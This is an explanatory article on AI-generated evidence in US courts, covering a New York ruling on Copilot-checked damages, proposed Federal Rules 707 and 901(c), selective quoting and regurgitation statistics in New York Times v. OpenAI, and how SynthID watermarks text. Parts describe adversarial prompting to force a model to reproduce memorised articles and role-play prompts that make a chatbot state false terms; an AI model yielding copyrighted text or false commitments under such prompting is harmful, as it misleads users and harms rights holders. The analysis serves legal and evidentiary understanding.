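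Owen's expert, Charles Ranson, wrote a report on damages midway through the hearing. He assumed that a sale in 2004 would have raised $250,000, and estimated what that sum would have earned in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, which holds shares and bonds. He had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. But he could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it reached its answers.

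The judge, Jonathan Schopf, used a court computer to ask Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 through 31 January 2021. Copilot answered $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on using Copilot to generate evidence for a court.

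Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and it replied that experts should always verify them. He took this as a sign that the developers recognised the need for human supervision. Like Grok's contradictory statements about its own conduct, the reply is weak evidence either way.

Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it. He added that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, where a judge examines whether experts in the field generally accept the method behind it. The judge decides how extensive the hearing should be.

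The ruling carries less weight than its wording suggests. Schopf had already found that Owen had not proved any breach of duty, so there were no damages to calculate. He had also rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to Copilot. Ranson counted losses from the end of 2004, more than three years before the trust owned the property, and ignored the $485,000 from the actual sale. The ruling also came from a trial-level court, so other New York judges do not have to follow it.

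The disclosure duty may not cover what Ranson did. Schopf distinguished AI-generated evidence from documents that people prepare with AI assistance, and he stated the duty only for AI-generated evidence. A report whose figures an expert calculates himself and then checks with Copilot looks more like a document prepared with AI assistance.

### What the three answers showed

Copilot's three answers to Schopf differed by at most about $2,800, or roughly 0.3%. They imply average growth of 8.64%, 8.65% and 8.66% a year, so a small difference in rounding could explain the whole gap. A difference that small would hardly matter in a rough check of someone else's arithmetic.

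The close agreement does not show that the answers were correct, because all three could have been based on the same wrong rate of return. Schopf could have tested their accuracy by compounding the fund's published yearly returns, but the decision records no such check. He drew a conclusion about reliability from an experiment that tested only how typical an answer was, and that used only three attempts.

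The forgotten prompt was a more serious problem than the variation. Schopf had to guess what Ranson had asked. Ranson could have used different dates, told Copilot to deduct fees, or used a leading prompt, such as pasting in his own total and asking whether it looked right. The mismatch between Ranson's figure and the answer Schopf received therefore proves little. If Ranson had saved the conversation, Susan Weber's lawyers could have repeated his question, changed one assumption at a time and compared the results with a spreadsheet.

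The duty Schopf announced would not necessarily solve this problem. Ranson's use of Copilot came out in testimony, but a lawyer can disclose such use and still be unable to produce the prompt. An expert who expects to testify should save the whole conversation, its date and the name of the model.

### Frye and Rule 702

Ordinary witnesses testify mainly about what they saw or did. Experts can also give opinions that depend on specialised knowledge. Jurors may find these opinions hard to assess, so judges screen them first. New York uses the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected evidence from an early lie detector. The test requires that experts in the relevant field generally accept the method behind the opinion.

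Ranson insisted that people in his field, trust management, generally accepted the use of Copilot for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted his testimony with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted software for analysing DNA after experts had explained the program's formulas at a full Frye hearing and cited peer-reviewed articles.

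General acceptance is an awkward test for a general-purpose chatbot because many accountants may use Copilot every day for tasks such as emails and spreadsheets before anyone has measured how well it calculates investment returns.

Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence instead. The party calling an expert must convince the judge that four conditions are more likely than not to be true:

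- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

Ranson would have had trouble with this test even if he had not used Copilot. His start date was wrong, which is a problem under (b), and he testified that he had skipped the industry's standard method because it was too costly, a problem under (c).

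But Rule 702 regulates witnesses, so it is unclear whether it applies when a lawyer in a federal case gives the court a printout of Copilot's answer without calling an expert. The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, has been studying this gap since 2023. Its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who ran the program but doesn't know how it works (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

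### Proposed Rule 707 as first published

The committee's proposed solution was a new Rule 707. In June 2025 its parent body, the Standing Committee, voted to publish the draft for comment, with only the Justice Department voting against. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, even Furman said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved".

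The draft of Rule 707 appeared in August 2025 and covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. The law firm Proskauer's article *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that such evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702(a) to (d) if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

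Suppose the customer's coffee machine catches fire. The customer uploads photographs to ChatGPT, which answers that a faulty heating element caused the fire, and the customer offers the printout in a federal lawsuit. An engineer who testified to the same conclusion would be giving an expert opinion, so Rule 707 would apply to the printout. The rule would not apply if the customer offered the shop chatbot's sentence about 60 days to prove what the shop had told them, because the sentence would not be offered as an expert's conclusion.

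The minutes attached to Furman's report list 59 written comments on the proposed rule by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* gives a total of more than 70, which may include late submissions.

### The arguments over Rule 707

Supporters of the proposed rule argue that AI conclusions can already reach a jury without a reliability check. A lay witness can present them, or a party can use a certificate under Rule 902(13), which addresses only the output's authenticity. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May 2026 that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who is connected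 to whom. A human analyst who drew those inferences would have to meet Rule 702.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group that opposes the rule, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that it would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Parties could take a rule on how to present AI conclusions without an expert as encouragement to do so, and the other side cannot cross-examine a printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that the published draft would have added a test where none clearly applies, but more lawyers might still try this route once a rule described it.

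The Justice Department objected mainly that the problem had not yet arisen. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. She also worried that the proposed rule would cover many familiar technologies that combine AI with other software. The department and the defenders both have a stake in the outcome, since prosecutors often introduce this kind of evidence and defenders have to challenge it. Owens had the better case on whether the problem exists, because she could point to actual examples. Shapiro's concern about the rule's scope was harder to answer, and most commenters also found "machine-generated" too broad.

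### The decision of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. It considered three redrafts and preferred a compromise, which Furman's report prints in full. The compromise replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a 2020 statute, and drops the exception for scientific instruments. It also states the four conditions of Rule 702 instead of referring to them, and requires a party to give reasonable notice that it intends to offer AI evidence.

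The most important change would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. This largely answers the Washington Legal Foundation's objection, because offering AI output would no longer be a cheap way to avoid hiring an expert. The expert might still not appear before the jury. Roth understood the wording to let an expert explain the system to the judge in a written statement.

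The accompanying note suggests that a judge examine, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators can access it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether its output can be reproduced. Ranson's check would have failed on reproducibility.

A party would have difficulty validating a chatbot's answer about a burnt coffee machine. A high score on engineering exams would not show how well the model identifies the cause of a fire from photographs. The party would also have to show that the tests covered the version of the model that gave the answer.

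### Rule 901(b)(9) and the word "accurate"

The existing Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing it and showing that it produces an accurate result. For a chat log, a shop's engineer could explain how the software records each message. That would help prove that the log matches the conversation, but not that the shop accepts returns for 60 days.

Rule 901(b)(9) also sets only the low standard that applies to authentication in general. Under Rule 702 or the proposed Rule 707, the party must persuade the judge that the output is more likely than not reliable. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules listed the relationship between Rules 901(b)(9) and 707 among the points its note should explain. Under the May draft of that note, evidence that passes Rule 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9),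 but passing Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to admit evidence that Rule 707 covers.

Professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for eliminating Rule 901(b)(9). The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines that proposal using federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026.

### Draft Rule 901(c): who must prove a fabrication

The committee's other draft, Rule 901(c), concerns evidence that someone may have faked with AI. It would sometimes require stronger proof of authenticity than the ordinary rule does. If the shop claimed that the customer had used AI to fabricate the whole conversation about returns, the draft would work as follows:

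1. The shop has to go first. It must produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the conversation. Simply calling it a fake is not enough.
2. If the shop succeeds, the customer must convince the judge that the conversation is more likely than not authentic. The customer's own testimony would ordinarily not be enough, although it would be under the existing rule.
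3. If the judge admits the conversation, the shop can still tell the jury that it is fake.

The shop would normally have to give notice before the trial that it intended to present evidence of fabrication.

Courts already tend to reject unsupported claims that evidence was faked. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a man challenged a video of a sexual assault by pointing out that AI can produce convincing fakes. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of the video because the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the man's hand, and he had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the recording. He would probably also have lost at step 1 of draft Rule 901(c).

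The draft would matter more when there are real grounds for suspicion. Daniel Capra, the professor who drafts the committee's proposals, cited a federal case in Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible claim that it was fake. Capra said the draft would change that result.

Committee members disagreed about how hard step 1 would be to meet. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if AI fakes are undetectable. If people rarely could, the rule would expose few fakes. Capra suggested looking for other signs, such as which device a file came from. Furman thought a defendant might succeed fairly easily by swearing that he was not the person in a video, in which case step 1 would stop few false accusations.

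The committee also doubted that the rule was needed yet. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who responded had encountered a claim that evidence was an AI fake. Among the others, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority favoured changing the rules. The survey covered only fakes that someone had alleged, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

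Although most of the debate concerned audio and video, the draft's definition of generative AI also covers systems that create text. The rule would therefore apply to a customer who had a language model write an imaginary conversation, but not to one who used a browser's developer tools to change "30" to "60". The second forgery involves no AI, though it is just as false and hard to detect. Some members asked whether the rule should cover every kind of forgery. Capra had reservations because a rule that broad would change settled law on, for example, authenticating social media posts.

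### Would either draft reach a selectively quoted chat?

Draft Rule 901(c) would not help a shop whose chatbot wrote "60 days" after a role-play request that the customer has cut from the conversation. When Shapiro asked about AI-generated images in child exploitation cases, Capra explained that the draft would not apply if the government openly presented the images as fabricated, because it would not be offering them as something they were not. By the same reasoning, the draft would not apply to the "60 days" answer, because generative AI wrote it and the customer is presenting it as a chatbot's answer. Cutting the earlier request isn't fabrication by AI either.

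Rule 707 would not help either if the customer quoted the sentence only to show what the chatbot had told them. But if a party relied on an answer as an expert's conclusion, the rule could expose selective quotation. Suppose the customer had asked ChatGPT fifty times about the fire and printed the only answer that blamed the heating element. A judge following the draft note would ask whether the output could be reproduced, and the customer would have trouble showing that it could. The text of the draft does not require a party to hand over every attempt, however, so the shop would have to ask for them.

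The existing remedies are still the useful ones for most selectively quoted chats. The shop can check its own log for the missing turns, request them under the rule of completeness, or question the customer about how many times they asked the chatbot.

### After the meeting of 15 October 2026

In May the committee postponed further work on both drafts until its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists for 15 October in Boston. The committee planned to hear from AI experts and trial lawyers in the morning and discuss their comments in the afternoon. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, the purpose was to decide whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to write it.

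The day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about AI fakes in US courts. Officials do not appear to have decided since then whether to publish or abandon either draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes them as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

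Neither rule is in force. The committee would have to publish the revised Rule 707 for a second round of comments, and it has never published Rule 901(c) for comment. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Furman said in May that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer. The committee did not, which adds at least a year. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away from taking effect.

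## Selected outputs and how typical they are: New York Times v. OpenAI

Excerpts from one user's chats can mislead because of what a lawyer leaves out. Someone who wants a particular answer can also start thousands of conversations and publish only the ones that produced it. Every published answer is then authentic but may not be typical.

This problem has been part of a copyright lawsuit since December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times alleges that the companies copied millions of its articles to train language models, and that the models can reproduce those articles on request. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

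### What Exhibit J showed

The best-known evidence in the Times's complaint is Exhibit J, which presents 100 examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing Times articles. For each example, the Times gave GPT-4 the opening of an article as a prompt. The exhibit prints the model's continuation beside the article's actual continuation, with the matching words in red, and long passages are nearly identical.

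These prompts work because a language model continues the text it receives. If an article appeared many times in the training data, for instance because other websites had copied it, training can make the article's exact wording the most likely continuation of its opening. Researchers call this memorisation and the copied output regurgitation.

A model is much more likely to regurgitate an article when prompted with the article's opening sentences than when asked an ordinary question about the news, because the opening sentences leave far fewer reasonable ways to continue. The complaint also included a ChatGPT conversation closer to everyday use. A user wrote that a paywall was blocking "Snow Fall", a Times feature about an avalanche, and asked for the first paragraph, which ChatGPT supplied.

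### The dispute over the number of attempts

In a blog post in January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug" and suggested that the Times might have "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". In its motion to dismiss the next month, OpenAI claimed that the Times had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the results in Exhibit J, and had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

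The Times replied in March 2024 that the hacking claim was false and irrelevant. It said it had simply prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that it needed to run such tests because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. This is a good answer to the charge of hacking, but it does not include the number of failed attempts.

OpenAI may have taken its number from its own records. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), which the Times and other publishers filed in July, OpenAI searched the logs of its API for the Exhibit J examples soon after the lawsuit began. Other software sends requests to the models through the API, so a short program can make tens of thousands of attempts without anyone typing them.

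Even if the number is right, its meaning depends on how the Times divided the attempts. It may have tried each of the 100 articles hundreds of times and kept the best result, in which case each example is a rare answer even to its own prompt. Or it may have tried tens of thousands of articles once each, in which case GPT-4 might reproduce those 100 nearly every time and most others never. Only a record that includes the failed attempts can show which is closer to what happened.

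Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI wanted Wang to order the publishers to produce the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J. The company also wanted to question under oath the consultant who had worked on the exhibit. Wang does not appear to have publicly ruled on either request.

The Times may have grounds to refuse, because US courts protect work product, the material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors in California, a federal judge held in 2024 that this protection covered prompts the authors' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT, and did not make the authors hand over the tests they had left out of their complaint. That decision does not bind Wang, but if other judges follow it, a party can publish its successful attempts and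 keep the failures secret.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The effect of many attempts can be calculated from p, the probability that one attempt produces a given answer, and n, the number of attempts.

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

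Suppose a chatbot gives a particular answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, and someone tries 20,000 times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9999^20,000, or about 0.135, so the chance of getting the answer at least once is about 86%. That person can probably publish an authentic answer that a user who asked once would almost certainly not get. The customer with the coffee machine needs far fewer attempts. If the shop's chatbot says "60 days" once in fifty chats on average, the customer has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in fifty new chats.

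If an answer has a small probability p of appearing on each attempt, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts, that is about 30,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of zero will not appear however often someone asks, so a single success proves that the answer is possible.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, which requires the same prompt, model and context each time. It does not apply to a search across many articles, where p may be close to 1 for a few and close to 0 for the rest.

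OpenAI's accusation also implies a minimum success rate for the prompts. "Tens of thousands" of attempts means fewer than 100,000, and Exhibit J contains 100 examples, so at least one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. The true rate could be much higher if the Times left out other successes. The rate applies only to prompts made from an article's opening and to the articles the Times chose.

### What to disclose with a selected answer

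Anyone who quotes a selected answer should say how many attempts they made, how many prompts they tried, and how they chose what to quote. The customer could write: "I asked this question in fifty new chats. One answer said 60 days, and the other forty-nine said 30." A reader can then see that the quoted answer is unusual.

The number of prompts matters because a person can also try different wordings. If the customer tried forty versions of the question and reported only the attempts made with the one that worked, the success rate would look much higher than it was. Readers also need to know how an example was chosen, because a match picked at random from 1,000 gives a fair idea of the group, while the longest is a poor guide to the other 999.

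The count of successes also needs a definition of success. The publishers' September 2026 brief uses a rule that an outsider could apply and get the same count, although it concerns copies in OpenAI's training data instead of answers. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the Times seeks an immediate ruling only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

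Readers must normally trust the person quoting a chatbot to report failed attempts honestly, though some designs for signed transcripts would record discarded answers automatically. Knowing who paid for a test also helps. OpenAI reports that the publishers' and authors' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026.

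### What one output can prove

The number of failed attempts matters much less if the question is whether GPT-4 can reproduce an article at all. Even if a model's chance of matching each word by luck were as high as 50%, it would match 100 words in a row only about once in 10^30 attempts. Luck therefore could not explain a long match, even after tens of thousands of attempts. The model must have learned the text in training or received it in its context.

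The prompt has to accompany the output, because if the prompt contained the whole article, a copy in the output would prove nothing about training. The prompts in Exhibit J contained only the openings of articles, so the continuations are strong evidence of memorisation. Short matches are weaker evidence, because a run of 20 words may be a politician's statement that hundreds of newspapers quoted.

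A single output that copies a Times article can help the Times prove that OpenAI used that article and that the model could reproduce it. Because the Times requested these copies itself, they are not evidence that any reader has used ChatGPT to get them.

How often readers get such copies affects OpenAI's main defence, fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Subscribers would have less reason to pay for the Times if they could routinely get its articles from ChatGPT. That particular harm is small if ChatGPT reproduces articles only once in a million chats, but the publishers also claim harm from summaries and from competing AI-written news.

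The parties disagree about how much weight to give outputs obtained with unusual prompts. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports OpenAI on fair use, includes the heading "Transformativeness is measured by outputs under realistic conditions." A use is transformative if it gives the work a new purpose, and on Sag's view Exhibit J would count for little. According to PPC Land, the publishers answer that OpenAI must prove that its copying does not harm existing or potential markets. Whichever side is right, Exhibit J does not measure how often such outputs occur, because the Times chose both the prompts and the examples.

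### The search for a fair sample

To estimate how often ChatGPT regurgitates articles in normal use, the parties needed a random sample of real users' chats. OpenAI held the logs, and they spent much of 2025 arguing about how many it should hand over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI cited the technical burden and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

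The sample could only include chats that still existed. According to a proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Wang raised the possibility at a January 2025 hearing that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their conversations to avoid liability. If they did, the remaining logs would contain too few of the chats most relevant to the case. In her May order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Wang pointed out that OpenAI's position implicitly assumed no material difference between the deleted and retained logs. On 13 May she had ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI objected that this forced it to keep chats users had chosen to erase.

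OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the entire sample, and in December she refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law reported. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

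OpenAI's proposal would have protected the privacy of many people uninvolved in the lawsuit, but the publishers would have had no way to look for matches that the company's search missed. Stein found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy. He noted that she had limited the sample to 20 million logs, that OpenAI was removing identifying details, and that a court order restricted use of the logs.

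The first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and Wang said in January that the data was "unusable", according to the publishers' motion. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these conversations dated from before the company introduced a filter to block regurgitation. A low rate of regurgitation after the filter was introduced would show that the filter works, but not how ChatGPT behaved before it.

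The publishers say the 88 million chats are two existing collections, of 78 million and 10 million, which OpenAI had assembled for internal tests. OpenAI had opposed handing them over partly because they were "non-representative". That is a fair objection to using them to estimate the overall rate of regurgitation, since a company may choose chats for a test because they are unusual, but they could still contain real examples of it.

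### What 20 million chats can show

Suppose an expert searched 20 million randomly chosen chats and found no copied articles. That would limit how often ChatGPT could be copying them, though it would not prove that it never does. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no copies is (1 − p)^20,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 20 million. At any higher rate, the search would find at least one copy more than 95% of the time, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 20 million.

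OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million (0.00012%). Allowing for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The brief says the expert for the Times and the Daily News group found almost the same rate, 0.00011%.

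According to the brief, the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words long. Many of the continuations in Exhibit J are far longer. If the two figures cover all the publishers' articles, nobody found passages that long in the sample, and the limit of 1.5 in 10 million applies to them. This strongly supports OpenAI's claim that the exhibit does not represent ordinary use.

Even at a rate of 1.2 per million, 10 billion chats would contain about 12,000 cases of verbatim regurgitation, though most might reproduce only a sentence or two.

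The rate also depends on which chats are counted. Most people in the sample were presumably asking about recipes, homework or computer code. To measure how ChatGPT responds to requests for Times articles, an expert would have to count only the chats that contain one. If there were 2,000 such chats and all 24 cases came from them, the rate would be 1.2%, or 10,000 times the rate for the whole sample. OpenAI's brief does not give the actual rate for these chats, though an expert could calculate it from the logs.

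An average over all 20 million chats can also hide changes over time. If all 24 cases came from an early model that accounted for a tenth of the sample, that model's rate would be 12 per million and the others' would be close to zero.

Both sides also ran their own tests, which OpenAI's brief and PPC Land describe:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real chats | 20 million chats | 24 verbatim matches |
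| Both sides' experts searched real chats | 108 million chats | 68 alleged matches in their opening reports |
| OpenAI's expert asked about randomly selected articles | 710 articles, more than 68,000 answers | No matches |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force copying | 19 articles, more than 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of an article's content |
| Publishers' experts tried to force copying | More than 250 million prompts | Partial matches for under 2.6% of articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

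None of the 68,000 answers in the test of 710 articles contained regurgitated text. The number of articles is a better guide to how rare regurgitation is than the number of answers, because about 96 answers concerned each article, and if GPT-4 has not memorised an article, asking again will not produce a match. With no matches among 710 articles, the same calculation limits the share that these prompts could extract to about 0.4%. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles, so the result is compatible with ChatGPT reproducing text from as many as 45,000 of them.

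The average of 2.3% in the next test has a similar weakness. The model may have reproduced a sentence or two from each of the 19 articles, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the others. The second result would be much better evidence that the model can reproduce an article.

OpenAI argues that the publishers' 250 million prompts were an extreme effort that no ordinary user would make. The publishers' experts also used non-public models and settings available only through the API. OpenAI is right that such a test cannot measure what users normally see. It is better suited to measuring how much a model has memorised, and even 2% of 10 million articles would be 200,000 articles. OpenAI also compares the average of under 4.4% with the 16% of a book that experts extracted in an earlier lawsuit over Google Books, where a federal appeals court found fair use. That comparison concerns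 how much of a work someone can extract with effort, so it would not help a reader judge how typical Exhibit J is.

### The motion for sanctions

All of these calculations assume that the 20 million chats are a fair sample, which the publishers deny. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. The request, which O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, described as an escalation, makes several allegations about the logs:

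- OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting logs after Wang's order of 13 May 2025. They included chats that users had erased and chats from users who had turned off saving.
- More than a million of the chats selected for the sample, about 5%, disappeared before OpenAI produced it. The company replaced them with others.
- OpenAI replaced a further 731,402 chats because of what it called a "processing error". The publishers put all the replacements at about 10% of the sample.
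- OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs.
- The company told the court that it could not readily search its logs for the publishers' articles, although it had already built tools to search large collections of chats.

Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot check the most serious claims. Wang's rulings give the publishers some support. According to their motion, she found that OpenAI's objections had obstructed the questioning of its witness, Vincent Monaco, and ordered him to testify again.

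The publishers also complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs, which made them unsearchable. Compression threatens the sample less than deletion does, because OpenAI could retrieve and decompress the logs, so those chats could still be selected. Monaco's estimates of the cost of preparing the sample assumed that OpenAI could do this.

The replacements would matter if the lost chats differed from the ones that took their place. Suppose two million of the 20 million chats were replacements, and the lost chats had contained regurgitation ten times as often as the rest. The original sample would then have had about 46 cases instead of 24, which would nearly double the rate, but only to 2.3 per million. About one in every 1,000 lost chats would have had to contain regurgitation for the rate in the original sample to reach even one in 10,000.

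Chats that disappeared before anyone drew the sample are a bigger problem, because nobody can put a similar limit on their effect. If most people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles erased their conversations, even a perfect sample of the surviving logs would miss them, however large it was. Wang had ordered a test that could reveal such a gap, in which OpenAI searched recent logs it had not yet deleted or compressed. The result is redacted in the public version of the motion.

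The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had searched the web. In those chats the model can read an article while preparing its answer, so it may copy text it never memorised. The collections of 78 million and 10 million contain no such chats, which makes the damaged sample the main source of evidence about them. That sample covers only consumer accounts, so if OpenAI did destroy its API logs, nobody can measure how often business customers' software received copied articles. The Times and its consultant may have the only full record of the attempts behind Exhibit J, unless OpenAI saved the results of its early search.

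OpenAI disputes the publishers' account. In its August answer, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence. According to Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI's position was that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices. OpenAI had told the publishers in May that the collection of 78 million chats had been available for them to inspect since April 2025. The publishers reply that, if so, OpenAI had spent months opposing the release of data it had already provided.

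The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose. They want to keep using the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works and uses their articles, not as a representative set. A biased sample can still contain real examples of copying, so the two requests are more consistent than they sound.

They also ask the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury that the finding is binding. This could be a fair penalty if OpenAI destroyed the evidence. The finding would settle the question for this lawsuit, but a journalist could not cite it as a measurement of how often ChatGPT copies articles.

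The court does not appear to have decided the motion. In March, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. In her first response to the new one, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), she told the parties to propose a schedule for their remaining briefs by 17 July. The motion was still pending in September, when OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein to decide major parts of the case without a trial. According to PPC Land, the publishers left their claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs out of their request because they wanted a ruling on sanctions first. Hendrix reported that, as of 11 November, Stein had not yet taken up fair use.

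## Watermarks and content labels on text: SynthID and C2PA

Without a shared link, server log or witness, a reader may still be able to tell whether a chatbot wrote the quoted words, because several AI companies now mark their models' text. The mark is either a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, or a content label, which is a signed record attached to the text. Companies adopted both to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing, not to check quotations.

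The alternatives to marking text are worse. A provider could search for a match among all the answers its models have written, but it would have to store all its users' conversations. Detection software that looks for the typical style of AI writing needs no help from the provider, but it makes many mistakes. OpenAI shelved its own detector in 2023, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS).

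### How SynthID-Text marks an answer

The best-documented text watermark is SynthID-Text, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain that it leaves the model itself alone and changes only the sampling of each next token. It chooses the token through a knockout tournament:

1. The software computes a hash from a secret key and the previous four tokens.
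2. From that hash, it gives every possible next token a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. It draws the competitors at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times.
4. It pairs the competitors at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance decides a tie.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token of the answer.

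Suppose the chatbot of the shop in the coffee-machine dispute has written "Yes, you can return the". The model gives "machine" a probability of 50%, "item" 30% and "product" 20%. For a tournament of two rounds, the key and the words "you can return the" produce these scores:

| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| machine | 0 | 1 |
| item | 1 | 0 |
| product | 1 | 1 |

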